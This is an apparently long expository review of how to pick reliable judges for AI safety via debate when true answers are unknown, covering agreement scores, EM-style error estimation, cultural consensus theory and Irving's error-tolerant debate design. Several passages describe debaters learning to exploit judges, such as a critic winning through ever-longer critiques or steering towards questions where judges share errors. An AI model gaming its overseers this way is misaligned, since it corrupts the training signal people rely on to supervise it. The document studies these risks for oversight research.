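# Choosing reliable judges for AI debate when the right answer is unknown

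## Why debate needs good judges, and what a filter would do

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that people cannot answer or check unaided. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue for opposing answers. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and decides which debater is right, and developers train the debaters to win. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) presented the method as a response to the problem of scalable oversight, which is how to give useful feedback to a system that knows more than the person giving it. Because the debaters learn to give whatever kind of answer wins, a judge who picks misleading answers over true ones will train them to mislead.

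A year later, in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell asked how to find people who judge debates well. They suggested comparing each candidate's verdicts with those of other judges, people with more time to think, or experts, which can be done without knowing the right answer. Few debate experiments have tested whether this comparison identifies the better judges, so most of the relevant evidence comes from forecasting, medicine, law and survey research.

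### How a debate works

In Irving and Askell's example, a traveller asks an AI assistant where to go on vacation. One debater, Red, answers Alaska. The other, Blue, answers Bali, and the traveller, who is also the judge, may lean towards this because Bali is warmer. Red objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Blue replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. Red has nothing to add, and Blue wins.

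The traveller has heard nothing about jet lag, the length of the flight or the weather in January. The debate followed one path through a large tree of possible arguments. The reason to trust that path is that a skilled Red would have chosen the objection most likely to succeed, so its failure is evidence that the others would have failed too. This reasoning assumes that the debaters are about equally skilled and that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues call the second assumption their central claim.

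The argument for debate draws on an analogy from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by how hard they are to solve. In the analogy, a fast procedure H stands in for the judge. Working alone, the judge can settle a question q only if H(q) settles it. If a single AI system proposes an answer x, the judge can check H(q, x), which covers every problem whose solutions are easy to verify. If an opponent then searches for the best objection y, the judge can settle the harder question of whether some answer survives all objections, meaning that there is an x such that H(q, x, y) holds for every y. Longer debates can settle still harder questions, up to those in PSPACE, the class of all problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. However, the theorem assumes that one can *choose*, for each such problem, a judge H for which perfect play gives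 the right answer, whereas human judges come with whatever reasoning habits they already have.

### From verdict to training signal

In the original scheme, debate is a zero-sum game, and the system improves by debating a copy of itself. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes human judges who read the debate, or some output from it, and decide who is right. Developers then reward the models based on that decision. Human time is expensive, so Irving and colleagues suggested training another model to predict human verdicts and using it to judge most debates.

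In a Google DeepMind experiment, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), one debater, Alice, solved a mathematics problem and another, Bob, criticised the solution. A weaker model then judged the exchange eight times. If six of the eight votes went to Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. Training made the better-rewarded behaviour more frequent.

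That calculation doesn't include the right answer, so a wrong verdict influences the debaters as strongly as a correct one. If the judge regularly makes the same mistake, the debaters can learn to cause it. Something similar happened in preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, which had no word limit on critiques. Bob's critiques grew much longer, and Bob won on almost all problems because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words restored the balance. Under those limits, the judge's verdicts tracked correctness for much longer than when the judge saw only Alice's solution.

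### The judge as the thing that debate amplifies

Irving and Askell conjectured that debate works as an amplifier. A biased judge who gives up the bias once a debater exposes it could preside over unbiased debates. A judge with strong confirmation bias might accept misleading evidence and refuse to hear what is wrong with it, so a debater's best strategy would be to exploit the bias. If this is right, debate should work for judges above some threshold of ability and fail for judges below it.

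Debate removed most of the judge's errors in the first experiment to test it, and the rest were concentrated where the judge was weakest. Irving and colleagues used a small image classifier to judge handwritten digits that it could not see in full. Given six random pixels, the classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, the honest debater won on 88.9% of the images. The lies that succeeded clustered on the digits 8 and 9, because the judge easily mistook a 5 for an 8 or a 4 for a 9.

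The evidence from language models is less consistent. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to judge debates while holding either a true or a false general belief about the topic. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% before the debate to 93.4% after it with the true belief, and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with the false one. These results fit the idea that debate amplifies a judge's initial leaning, though the shifts are small and an instruction is a poor substitute for a real conviction. But Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2% when given the false belief, and human judges improved from 41.3% to 57.6%, although about half of them began with a mistaken general belief.

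Irving and Askell called the threshold an intuition and gave two reasons why it might not be clean. The region between success and failure could be very wide, or the threshold could vary so much between questions that even strong judges would fall short on many of them. Later work gives some weight to the second worry. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge, and debate improved the verdicts in three. The judge's raw ability did not predict which three, but two other factors together did: whether the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and whether the judge checked the critic's claims instead of merely summarising them. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are few, but their results are compatible with those of Kenton and colleagues,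 who found that a weaker judge was exploited sooner and that an extra round of debate could make up for this. The threshold probably depends on the debaters and the rules as well as the question, which makes it harder to say how good a selected judge needs to be.

### Grading judges without an answer key

Debate is for questions with no other source of truth. Irving and Askell point out that if such a source existed, developers would train models on it directly and wouldn't need a debate. This rules out the obvious way to find good judges for these questions, which is to measure their accuracy, the share of their verdicts that match the known answers. Accuracy is simple to compute when the experimenters have the answers and the judge doesn't, but here the experimenters don't have them either.

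Irving and Askell took forecasting as their model. Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project found that some amateurs predicted world events much better than their peers and than many professionals. These "superforecasters" stayed accurate for years, which makes luck an unlikely explanation. Their skill came from identifiable methods and habits of thought, and improved with practice and teamwork. Irving and Askell hoped that a similar research programme could find, train or assemble "superjudges". The analogy gives some reason to expect that judging skill exists and lasts. It helps much less with detecting that skill, because a forecast can be checked once the election or other event has happened, while the questions debate is meant for have no later event that reveals the answer.

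Researchers can still measure judges on substitute questions. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) staged debates about science-fiction stories that the debaters had read and the judge had not. Judges were right in 84% of the debates. Accuracy was 74% in consultancy, where a single adviser, equally likely to be assigned the right or the wrong answer, argues to the judge with no opponent to contradict it. The 10-point gap therefore measures what the second debater contributes.

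The judges in this experiment also stated probabilities, which makes it possible to measure their calibration, or how well their stated confidence matches the share of their verdicts that are right. When a well-calibrated judge gives verdicts at 70% confidence, about 70% of them are correct. A judge who is right four times in five but claims certainty every time is fairly accurate but badly calibrated. Michael and colleagues scored each judge by the base-2 logarithm of the probability placed on the correct answer, minus a small penalty for every extra round. A judge who gave the right answer 70% got about −0.5 before the penalty, and one who gave it 5% got about −4.3, so overstating confidence risked a much lower score. The judges were reasonably calibrated overall, but overconfident when they claimed to be very sure.

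### The 2019 proposal

Distinguishing good judges from bad ones is the second of seven questions that Irving and Askell put to social scientists. Their answer takes up only a few sentences. People probably differ in how well they judge debates, and many filters might identify the better ones. A filter, in this sense, is a rule that keeps, drops or weights judges according to a score. The candidates form the judge pool, and the score comes from comparing each candidate with a reference verdict, for which Irving and Askell name three possible sources:

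- the verdicts of other judges on the same debates, for instance the majority's;
- the verdicts of people who had more time to think;
- the verdicts of known experts, with the caution that expertise in a subject may be quite different from skill in judging debates about it.

Part of the idea comes from the 2018 paper, in which Irving and colleagues suggested giving better judges more weight. They proposed identifying these judges by comparing their judgments with a majority vote or by testing them independently, for example for open-mindedness.

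Irving and Askell would like filters that work without an independent source of truth, or truth-free filters for short. A judge's accuracy is the share of debates on which their verdict matches the true answer. The filter instead scores the judge by the share on which their verdict matches a reference verdict, which can be computed without knowing the true answer. Using expert verdicts as the reference only partly removes the need for an independent source of truth, because someone must first decide who the experts are, and that usually requires some record of their having been right.

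Replacing t with r can rank a worse judge above a better one. Suppose the reference is wrong on ten debates out of a hundred, each with two possible answers. A judge who is right on all hundred scores 90%, while a judge who makes exactly the same ten mistakes as the reference scores 100%. A filter can therefore reward shared error, a mistake that many judges make on the same question for the same reason.

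For this reason, the proposal requires known answers to test the filter, even though the filter itself doesn't use them. Experimenters would run the filter on questions with known answers and check whether the judges it keeps are more accurate. If they are, experimenters could then use it on questions that nobody can mark. That step assumes that judging skill carries over from one subject to another, which Irving and Askell list as a separate open question.

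Irving and Askell caution that any filter needs careful scrutiny in case it biases the choice of judges, and that it is "not obvious a priori that good filters exist". Bias is most worrying for questions that involve values. Irving and Askell expect some moral disagreement between people and cultures to survive any amount of knowledge and reflection, so a judge who keeps departing from the majority may be careless or may hold a minority view. An agreement score, the share of a judge's verdicts that match those of other judges, would be low in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

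### Filtering, training and pooling

Filtering changes who judges. Irving and Askell separately discuss two other remedies, training, which tries to improve the same people through practice, peer review or instruction in mapping arguments, and pooling, which combines several people's verdicts into one, most simply by majority vote. Carro and colleagues got their best human results from pooling. Votes weighted by confidence were right 65.3% of the time after the debate, up from 45.8% before it. They also tried keeping only the verdicts that people gave with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, which raised accuracy from 61.3% to 75.0% but left only 27.6% of the verdicts. This method selects verdicts rather than judges, and a filter for judges would have had no track records to use because each participant judged a single debate.

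These boundaries are less clear when raters are given different weights. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in its research agenda *Cognitive Science*, asks whether giving less weight to poorly calibrated raters would improve AI training. That would be a filter by the definition above, but not a truth-free one, because measuring calibration requires known answers. AISI also lists pooling, discussion and extra time for reflection as open problems, and credits the 2019 paper as the inspiration. *AI alignment is a human problem*, a more recent paper by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, including Irving, calls the cognitive and social properties of human judgements in AI training "strikingly under-examined".

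The main reason to use a majority, a slow judge or an expert to select other judges, rather than to decide every debate, is the number of debates. Irving and Askell could not rule out that aligning an advanced system would take thousands to tens of thousands of people and millions of short interactions. A panel of experts could not judge that many debates, and judges could not spend an afternoon on each one. A few hundred would be feasible, and those verdicts could determine who judges the rest.

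## Theory: what agreement between judges can reveal about accuracy

Agreement with other judges is the easiest to get of the scores that Irving and Askell suggested, because a developer whose judges read some of the same debates already has the data. Statisticians worked out what such data can reveal long before anyone proposed AI debate. They studied doctors who disagreed about diagnoses, anthropologists' informants who disagreed about their own culture and, later, online workers who disagreed about how to label data, often in cases where nobody could look up the right answer. Most of their results assume that judges are right more often than wrong and make their mistakes independently of each other. Independence is hard to defend in debate, because every judge reads the same arguments from debaters trained to persuade.

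### How agreement depends on accuracy

Suppose two judges read the same debates, each with two possible answers. One judge is right with probability p and the other with probability q, and a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other neither more nor less likely. They agree when both are right, which has probability pq, and when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − q). (With only two answers, two wrong verdicts are always the same verdict.) Their agreement rate is therefore

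pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = (1 − q) + p(2q − 1).

For a fixed q, the agreement rate is linear in p, with slope 2q − 1. If q is above one half, a more accurate first judge agrees with the second more often. If q is exactly one half, they agree half the time, however accurate the first judge is. If q is below one half, a more accurate first judge agrees with the second less often.

The slope also determines how well agreement separates good judges from bad ones. When q is 0.6, a judge who is right 90% of the time agrees with the other judge on 58% of debates, and a judge who is right 60% of the time agrees on 52%, so a 30-point difference in accuracy produces only a 6-point difference in agreement. When q is 0.8, the two rates are 74% and 56%, an 18-point difference. Over 100 debates, chance typically moves an agreement rate by about 5 points, which could easily hide the 6-point difference, so agreement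 works best as a filter when the pool of judges is already good.

In practice nobody knows whether a particular reference judge beats chance. In *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019) therefore averaged each person's agreement with everyone else in the pool. The expected gap between two people's scores is then their difference in accuracy, multiplied by (N − 2)/(N − 1) for a pool of N people and by 2q − 1, where q is now the average accuracy of the other N − 2 people. The more accurate person has the higher expected score as long as that average is above one half, even if some of those people do worse than chance.

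Kurvers and colleagues also simulated groups of ten people whose accuracies came from many different distributions. In some runs, they tied everyone's successes and failures to those of one "opinion leader". Agreement still correlated with accuracy in nearly every simulation where average accuracy was above one half, though more weakly. They found the same correlation in four real datasets. But the simulated ties between people were equally strong on every kind of case, and Kurvers and colleagues warn that the result can fail when some cases or subgroups produce more correlated answers than others.

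### Working out accuracy from three judges

An agreement score only ranks judges. With three judges it is possible to go further and calculate how accurate each of them is.

The agreement rate between two judges is not enough to determine how accurate each one is. If they agree on 62% of debates, they might be right 80% and 70% of the time, or 90% and 65%, among many other combinations. A third judge adds one unknown accuracy but two agreement rates, which gives three equations for three unknowns.

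The algebra is easier if we measure each judge's accuracy relative to guessing. Let d = 2p − 1, which is 1 for a judge who is always right, 0 for one who guesses and −1 for one who is always wrong. *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (Bonald and Combes, 2016) calls this number the judge's reliability. If two judges agree at rate s, the formula above becomes 2s − 1 = d₁d₂, the product of their reliabilities.

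Now suppose that judges A and B agree on 74% of debates, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two products that involve A and dividing by the one that doesn't leaves the square of A's reliability:

0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64.

A's reliability is therefore 0.8, which means A is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for B and 70% for C, and none of these estimates uses an answer key.

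The calculation needs a lot of shared debates. Joglekar, Garcia-Molina and Parameswaran (2014) worked out confidence intervals for it in *Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms*. They simulated three workers who answered the same 100 questions, with error rates of 10%, 20% or 30%, and the 50% confidence interval for a worker's error rate was about 7 points wide on average. A 95% interval would be nearly three times as wide, so a judge who appeared to be right 80% of the time might be right 70% or 90% of the time.

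Weak pools make this much worse, because the calculation divides by a number close to zero when the other two judges are barely better than chance. Bonald and Combes proved a bound in which the number of questions needed for a given precision grows as 1/d⁴, where d is the reliability of the best pair of other judges. By that bound, judges who are right 60% of the time need 81 times as many debates as judges who are right 80% of the time. The number also quadruples if each judge reads half as large a share of the debates, because two judges then read the same debate less often.

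### Why reversed verdicts look the same

A's reliability is a square root of 0.64, so it could be −0.8 instead of 0.8. If A, B and C were right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, they would agree with each other exactly as often as if they were right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, because two judges who both reverse all their verdicts still agree on the same debates. More data would not show which set of accuracies is correct, because, as Bonald and Combes show, when either answer is equally likely to be right, changing the sign of every judge's reliability leaves the probability of every pattern of verdicts unchanged.

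The sign of the judges' reliabilities has to come from an assumption. Joglekar and colleagues assume that every judge is right more than half the time. Bonald and Combes make a weaker assumption, that at least three judges have nonzero reliability and the average reliability across the pool is positive.

The assumption that judges are right more often than wrong is safe for ordinary labelling work but riskier for debate, where the debaters may learn to exploit the judge. The human judges of Michael and colleagues were right well over half the time, but Claude Sonnet 4 was right only about 8% of the time when Carro and colleagues gave it a false belief. If judges' errors are independent, two judges who are each right 8% of the time would agree on 85% of debates, the same rate as two judges who are each right 92% of the time.

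### Estimating the judges and the answers together

The three-judge formula uses only pairs of verdicts and treats both answers alike. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) uses a more general method, still standard, to estimate the accuracy of the people who compile patient records when nobody knows the patient's true state. In one of its examples, five anaesthetists rated the same patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale, according to *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988).

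The method exploits a circularity. If the right answers were known, counting each judge's mistakes would be easy, and if each judge's error rates were known, it would be easy to work out the most probable answers. Neither is known, so the procedure alternates between them. Applied to debates between Red and Blue, it goes like this:

1. Guess the answers from the votes. If four of five judges chose Red, for instance, start with an 80% probability that Red is right.
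2. Treat these probabilities as correct. Calculate how often each judge picks Red when Red is right and when Blue is right, and in what share of debates Red is right.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that Red is right in each debate, so that accurate judges count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Statisticians call this procedure expectation-maximisation, or EM. It searches for the error rates and answer frequencies that would make the observed verdicts most probable.

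Step 3 can change the result of a vote. Suppose that judge A from the earlier example picks Red, while B and C pick Blue, and that both answers were equally likely at the start. If Red is right, the probability of these verdicts is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054. If Blue is right, it is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.056. The probability that Blue is right is therefore only 51%, so A's vote nearly balances the other two.

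*The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, by Passonneau and Carpenter, gives an example in which the minority is probably right. Two annotators choose category 1 and a third chooses category 2. But category 2 is four times as common, the first two annotators often choose category 1 by mistake, and the third is more accurate. Given all this, the probability that category 2 is right is 89%.

Estimating separate error rates for each answer also helps with judges who favor one speaking position. A judge might vote for the first speaker 90% of the time, regardless of who is right. If the first speaker is usually right, this judge will often agree with good judges and get a respectable agreement score. But Dawid and Skene's method gives this judge's votes no weight, because they are equally likely whichever answer is true.

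Walter and Irwig explain why this general version also needs at least three judges. With two possible answers, each judge has two unknown error rates, and the share of cases with each answer is also unknown, so three judges give seven unknowns. Three judges can produce eight patterns of verdicts, but the frequencies of these patterns must add up to the total, so only seven are independent, exactly as many as the unknowns. A fourth judge raises the unknowns to nine and the independent frequencies to fifteen. The surplus can be used to test whether the judges' errors are independent, though Walter and Irwig caution that the test may miss real dependence.

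They also give an example in which the conclusion depends on that assumption. Three experienced readers examined chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills, looking for thickening of the membrane around the lungs. The fitted model estimated that the second reader missed 36% of cases, against 24% and 25% for the others, and also raised more false alarms. This could mean that the second reader was less accurate, but Walter and Irwig point out that it could equally mean that the other two tended to make the same mistakes.

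EM can also settle on estimates that are better than all similar ones but not the best overall. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Spectral Methods meet EM*, reduced this risk by calculating a good first guess from correlations in the data, and proved that EM then learns at close to the fastest possible rate. But no starting guess can overcome the reversal problem. Passonneau and Carpenter write that the model "cannot separate the truth from the lies" if too many annotators are adversarial.

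### Cultural consensus theory

Anthropologists developed nearly the same mathematics for a different problem. A fieldworker asks members of a community how they classify diseases, for example, and gets conflicting answers without knowing which informants are knowledgeable. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) showed how to estimate both the informants' knowledge and the correct answers. The University of Manchester's *Cultural consensus analysis* compares this to losing the answer key to a test and recovering it from the people who took the test.

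Romney and colleagues assume that an informant knows the answer to a question with probability D, the informant's "competence", and otherwise guesses among L options. Two informants then give the same answer with probability D₁D₂ + (1 − D₁D₂)/L. With two options, D is the same as the reliability d above, and the formula reduces to the one for pairs of judges. With more options, people who guess wrongly tend to choose different wrong answers, so a match is better evidence of knowledge. Agreement is therefore least informative in debates, which have only two answers.

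The theory makes three assumptions. Every question has one correct answer that applies to all informants. Informants answer independently, so their answers are correlated only because each informant's answers are correlated with the truth. Each informant's competence is the same on every question, although Romney and colleagues found that the method tolerated some departure from this.

Part of this theory can be checked without an answer key. If the assumptions hold, the corrected match rate between any two people is the product of their competences, so one number per person should explain the whole table of agreements. Romney and colleagues check for this with factor analysis, which finds a few underlying quantities that account for many correlations. A single dominant factor, positive for everyone, fits the theory. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*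 (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) uses the same pattern to estimate the accuracy of machine-learning classifiers.

Romney and colleagues tested the method by giving 41 students 40 true-or-false general knowledge questions whose answers the researchers knew. They estimated each student's competence only from how well the student's answers matched those of other students. These estimates correlated at 0.93 with the students' actual scores, corrected for guessing. The main factor was five times as large as the next. The method also recovered the right answer to 39 of the 40 questions, and to 37 when it used only four students, two strong and two weak.

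The only failure in the full group was on the statement that the star of the film *Spartacus* had the last name Burton. Most of the students wrongly thought this was true. Romney and colleagues write that "we can never guard against such errors completely". One such question among 40 did little harm to the students' scores, but the harm grows when more questions are misleading and judges differ in how well they resist them.

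### When judges share errors

Judges can share errors even when no one is trying to mislead them. Walter and Irwig expect clinicians with similar training to misclassify the same patients, and Passonneau and Carpenter describe annotators who all overlooked the same hard-to-spot names in a text, so their agreement overstated their accuracy. Debate adds another source of shared error, because a debater can learn which false argument persuades most judges.

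Suppose a large pool of judges is right 80% of the time on ordinary questions, which make up four fifths of the total, and 30% of the time on the rest, which are misleading. The pool's overall accuracy is 70%, well above one half. Two candidates join, an independent judge and a conforming judge. Both are right on 80% of ordinary questions, but the independent judge is right on 70% of misleading ones and the conforming judge on only 20%.

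On ordinary questions, each candidate agrees with a random member of the pool 68% of the time. On misleading questions, the independent judge agrees with a random member 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of the time, and the conforming judge 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 62% of the time. The agreement scores in the table below weight ordinary questions by four fifths and misleading questions by one fifth. The table also shows each candidate's agreement with the pool's majority, and the accuracy that the three-judge formula would give if the other two judges came from the pool. In a large pool, the majority is nearly always right on ordinary questions and nearly always wrong on misleading ones.

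| Judge | True accuracy | Agreement with a pool member | Agreement with the majority | Accuracy by the three-judge formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 78% | 62.8% | 70% | 73% |
| Conforming | 68% | 66.8% | 80% | 80% |
| Typical pool member | 70% | 66.0% | 78% | 78% |

Every method ranks the worse candidate higher. Using the majority as the reference widens the gap from 4 points to 10, because the majority makes the pool's shared errors more consistently than any one member does. The three-judge formula also overestimates the pool's accuracy because it counts agreement on wrong answers as evidence of skill. Walter and Irwig had warned that correlated errors make observers look more accurate than they are and can make an observer who doesn't share them look less skilled.

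The conforming judge could score higher on agreement than the independent judge even if it were less accurate on ordinary questions. With 72% accuracy on those and 20% on the misleading ones, it would be right only 62% of the time overall, but its agreement rate would still be slightly higher, at 63.0% compared with 62.8%.

In this pool, an extra percentage point of accuracy on ordinary questions raises a judge's agreement score by 0.48 points, while an extra point on misleading questions lowers it by only 0.08. Filtering judges by agreement would therefore still help if they differed mainly in their accuracy on ordinary questions. It fails when they differ mainly in how well they resist a common error, which is the difference a developer would most want to detect if debaters were learning to exploit such errors.

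The single-factor check would probably miss the problem. In this example, one number per judge reproduces every agreement rate exactly except the one between the two candidates. They would agree on 62.0% of debates, while a single factor predicts 63.4%. Detecting a difference this small would take about 5,000 debates judged by both candidates.

Another option is to model the questions as well as the judges. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) extends Dawid and Skene's model with effects for how difficult each item is, how well it separates good raters from bad ones, and how easy it is to guess. This should help with questions that are merely hard, where judges come closer to guessing. But on a misleading question where, say, 70% of judges choose Blue and Red is right, the votes look the same as on a fairly easy question whose answer is Blue. Even strong evidence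 that there were two kinds of question would not show which kind the majority got wrong.

### Asking judges what others will say

Judges' predictions of each other's answers can provide some extra information. Drazen Prelec and colleagues proposed asking people for their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer, then choosing the answer that is more popular than people predicted. Kurvers and colleagues recommend this approach for "wicked" cases, where most people are wrong, because agreement scores don't identify the people who get them right.

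Suppose Red is right in a debate, but only 30 of 100 judges choose Red. The judges who chose Red noticed a flaw in Blue's case and expect most people to miss it, so on average they predict that 25% will choose Red. The other 70 see little reason for anyone to disagree with them and predict 13% on average. The average prediction across all 100 judges is about 17%. Red got 30%, which is more than predicted, so it is the surprisingly popular answer even though it lost the vote.

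Suppose judges know roughly how the vote would split in each case, say 30% for Red if Red is right and 5% for Red if Blue is right. A judge who isn't sure which is right will predict something in between. The actual vote for Red will therefore be higher than the average prediction if Red is right and lower if Blue is right, whether or not Red wins a majority.

A developer could use the surprisingly popular answer as the reference verdict and score judges by how often they chose it. This still wouldn't require knowing the right answer, and it could reward the independent judge in the earlier example. But judges would need a realistic idea of how others vote in each case, which is hard when the debate is about an unfamiliar subject. Some judges would also have to recognize the error, because if a false argument fools everyone to the same degree, their predictions contain no information that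 could correct it.

In *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, Wang, Liu and Chen (2021) compared ways of combining forecasts on 14 datasets. A method based on surprising popularity did well on some of them but not consistently. They preferred to select forecasters by peer prediction scores, which are designed to reward honest answers when nobody can check them. One such score estimates how often the reference is wrong and corrects for it. In the simplest case, where the reference is right at rate q, the correction solves the agreement formula for p, the judge's accuracy. A judge who agrees 74% of the time with a reference that is right 80% of the time has an accuracy of (0.74 − 0.2)/0.6, or 90%.

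Most peer prediction scores need no predictions about other people, so they are easier to collect. However, Wang and colleagues assume that the questions are alike and that forecasters' information is independent given the true answer. A hidden set of misleading questions violates these assumptions, as it does Dawid and Skene's.

### Designing debates that tolerate judges' errors

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) tries to change the debate so that it works even when judges share errors, rather than looking for judges who don't.

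In the theory behind debate, a complicated claim breaks down into a very large number of smaller questions that people can answer. There are too many to ask them all, so the debaters pick out the few that matter. Irving assumes that people answer at most a small fraction ε of these questions wrongly, and that nobody knows which ones. ε is relative to a distribution of questions, μ, which specifies how often each kind of question comes up.

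One debater, Alice, defends the claim and the other, Bob, attacks it. Irving also lets Bob choose a rule that marks some questions, up to a fraction ε of μ. Whenever the debate turns to a marked question, Bob may replace the human answer with any other. If Alice's case depends on one human answer, Bob can mark that question and win. Alice can therefore beat a perfect Bob only with an argument that would hold up whichever ε-fraction of the answers were wrong. In the earlier example, where the majority is wrong on a fifth of the questions, ε would have to be at least 20%.

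Bob's rule might cover far too many questions to write down, so Irving proposes saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate begins. Cliff decides whether each question that comes up is marked, starting from the same saved state each time so that the decisions stay consistent. Testing Cliff on random questions from μ shows whether Cliff marks too many. Irving acknowledges the difficulty that Cliff must have worked out a great deal in advance.

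The choice of μ is a more serious problem. People may be wrong on only 1% of ordinary questions, but debaters who have trained for a long time could steer towards strange questions that fall mostly within that 1%. Irving concludes that a low error rate on ordinary questions isn't enough to make debate safe. Filtering judges is limited for the same reason, because judges who do well on ordinary questions may do badly on the ones that trained debaters choose.

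In the comments on Irving's post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could decide on a value for ε. Irving wanted assumptions about people that experiments could verify, but for many important questions we have no true answers to compare with the human ones. The same problem makes it difficult to choose judges. Although the protocol no longer requires anyone to know where the judges are wrong, someone still has to know how often they are wrong to set ε.

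Dai also doubted that Alice could defend many claims against Bob's new power. He compared the human judges to a hypothetical oracle that can tell whether any computer program will eventually stop. In a debate about one program, Bob could reject every relevant oracle answer, because these would be a tiny fraction of the answers about all possible programs. With human judges, if μ covered a million equally likely questions and ε were 1%, Bob could rewrite 10,000 answers. If a debate consulted people on 50 questions, he could rewrite all 50 answers and leave Alice with nothing to rely on. Dai noted that this assumes Bob chooses the rule after seeing the question under debate, as in Irving's version with Cliff.

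Irving's reply dealt only with the choice of ε and offered two options. Developers could raise ε until the system stopped making progress on useful work and then lower it a little, which he admitted "isn't amazing" because it sets the safety margin by how large an ε the system can tolerate and still make progress. Where more resources produce more accurate answers, they could instead have larger and more expert teams spend longer on a sample of the questions and see how often the usual judges differ from them. That would give some idea of ε if μ were known, which Irving called hard. It also assumes that the other two references from the 2019 proposal, people with more time and people with more expertise, are closer to the truth than the judges they are checking.

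## Tests on answered questions: are judges who agree with others more accurate?

How well an agreement score works depends on how often people make the same mistakes, which only data can show. Researchers have tested this by scoring people on how much they agree with others, then marking their answers. Among doctors, forecasters and students, those who agreed more with their peers were also more accurate. The evidence for AI judges is weaker, because language models from different companies tend to get the same questions wrong. None of the studies of people included a debater who tried to persuade them of a wrong answer.

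### Doctors, forecasters and city sizes

In each of the four real datasets that Kurvers and colleagues used, many people answered the same two-choice questions. The table shows how closely people's average agreement with the others tracked their accuracy.

| Question | People | Cases | Source of the right answer | Correlation of agreement with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does this mammogram call for further examination? | 101 radiologists | 155 | Whether cancer appeared in follow-up | 0.56 |
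| Is this skin lesion a melanoma? | 40 dermatologists | 108 | Laboratory examination of the tissue | 0.83 |
| Will this political or economic event happen? | 90 forecasters | 94 | What happened | 0.84 |
| Which of these two US cities has more inhabitants? | 99 students | 1,000 | Census figures | 0.84 |

These are rank correlations, which equal 1 when ranking people by agreement gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy, and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. For the medical tasks, Kurvers and colleagues used balanced accuracy, the average of the share of cancers a doctor caught and the share of healthy cases the doctor cleared. Only 27 of the 155 women had cancer, so a radiologist who recalled nobody would be right 83% of the time but have a balanced accuracy of 50%.

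That imbalance may be one reason the correlation is lowest for mammograms. The agreement score is a plain percentage, so a radiologist who recalls too few women still agrees with colleagues about most of the healthy ones. Imbalance can't be the whole explanation, because only a quarter of the skin lesions were melanomas and the correlation for skin lesions was much higher.

Accurate people gave similar answers, while inaccurate people differed both from them and from each other. Agreement with others is a sign of accuracy when people make different mistakes, but judges in a debate may make the same ones.

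A correlation calculated on one set of cases doesn't show that a filter would work on new cases, so Kurvers and colleagues ranked people by their agreement on only a random sample of up to 60 cases. They kept the top 50%, 25% or 5% and measured this group's accuracy on other cases, repeating the procedure 1,000 times for each sample size. In all four datasets, the people they kept were clearly more accurate than the pool's average. The gain was larger with more cases and stricter cuts. About 20 to 30 cases were enough to reliably identify both strong and weak performers. That is far fewer than the three-judge formula requires, probably because a filter needs only a rough ranking and each score averages agreement with dozens of other people.

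Selecting judges by score raises average accuracy more when the judges differ more in accuracy, and hardly at all when they are about equally good. If accuracy follows a bell curve, keeping the top quarter of judges on a score that correlates at r with accuracy raises the average by about 1.27 × r standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 8 points, the gain would be about 8.5 points at a correlation of 0.84 and 5.7 points at 0.56.

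The people in these datasets were also unusually persistent. The original researchers invited 409 radiologists, of whom 101 completed the work, and Kurvers and colleagues kept only forecasters who had answered all 94 questions. A pool of online workers would probably contain more careless judges, who should be easy to identify by their low agreement scores.

Kurvers and colleagues also found the weakness that theory predicts. People who agreed more with others were more accurate on the cases the majority got right, but not on the ones it got wrong. The overall correlations between agreement and accuracy were high because average accuracy was well above one half in all four datasets.

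Kurvers and colleagues also used agreement to select groups. Trios whose members agreed more with one another reached better majority decisions, which seems to contradict the common advice to seek diversity. In these datasets, the members' extra accuracy mattered more than any loss of diversity. The results for AI panels below suggest that the loss of diversity can matter more.

### Scoring forecasts against the crowd

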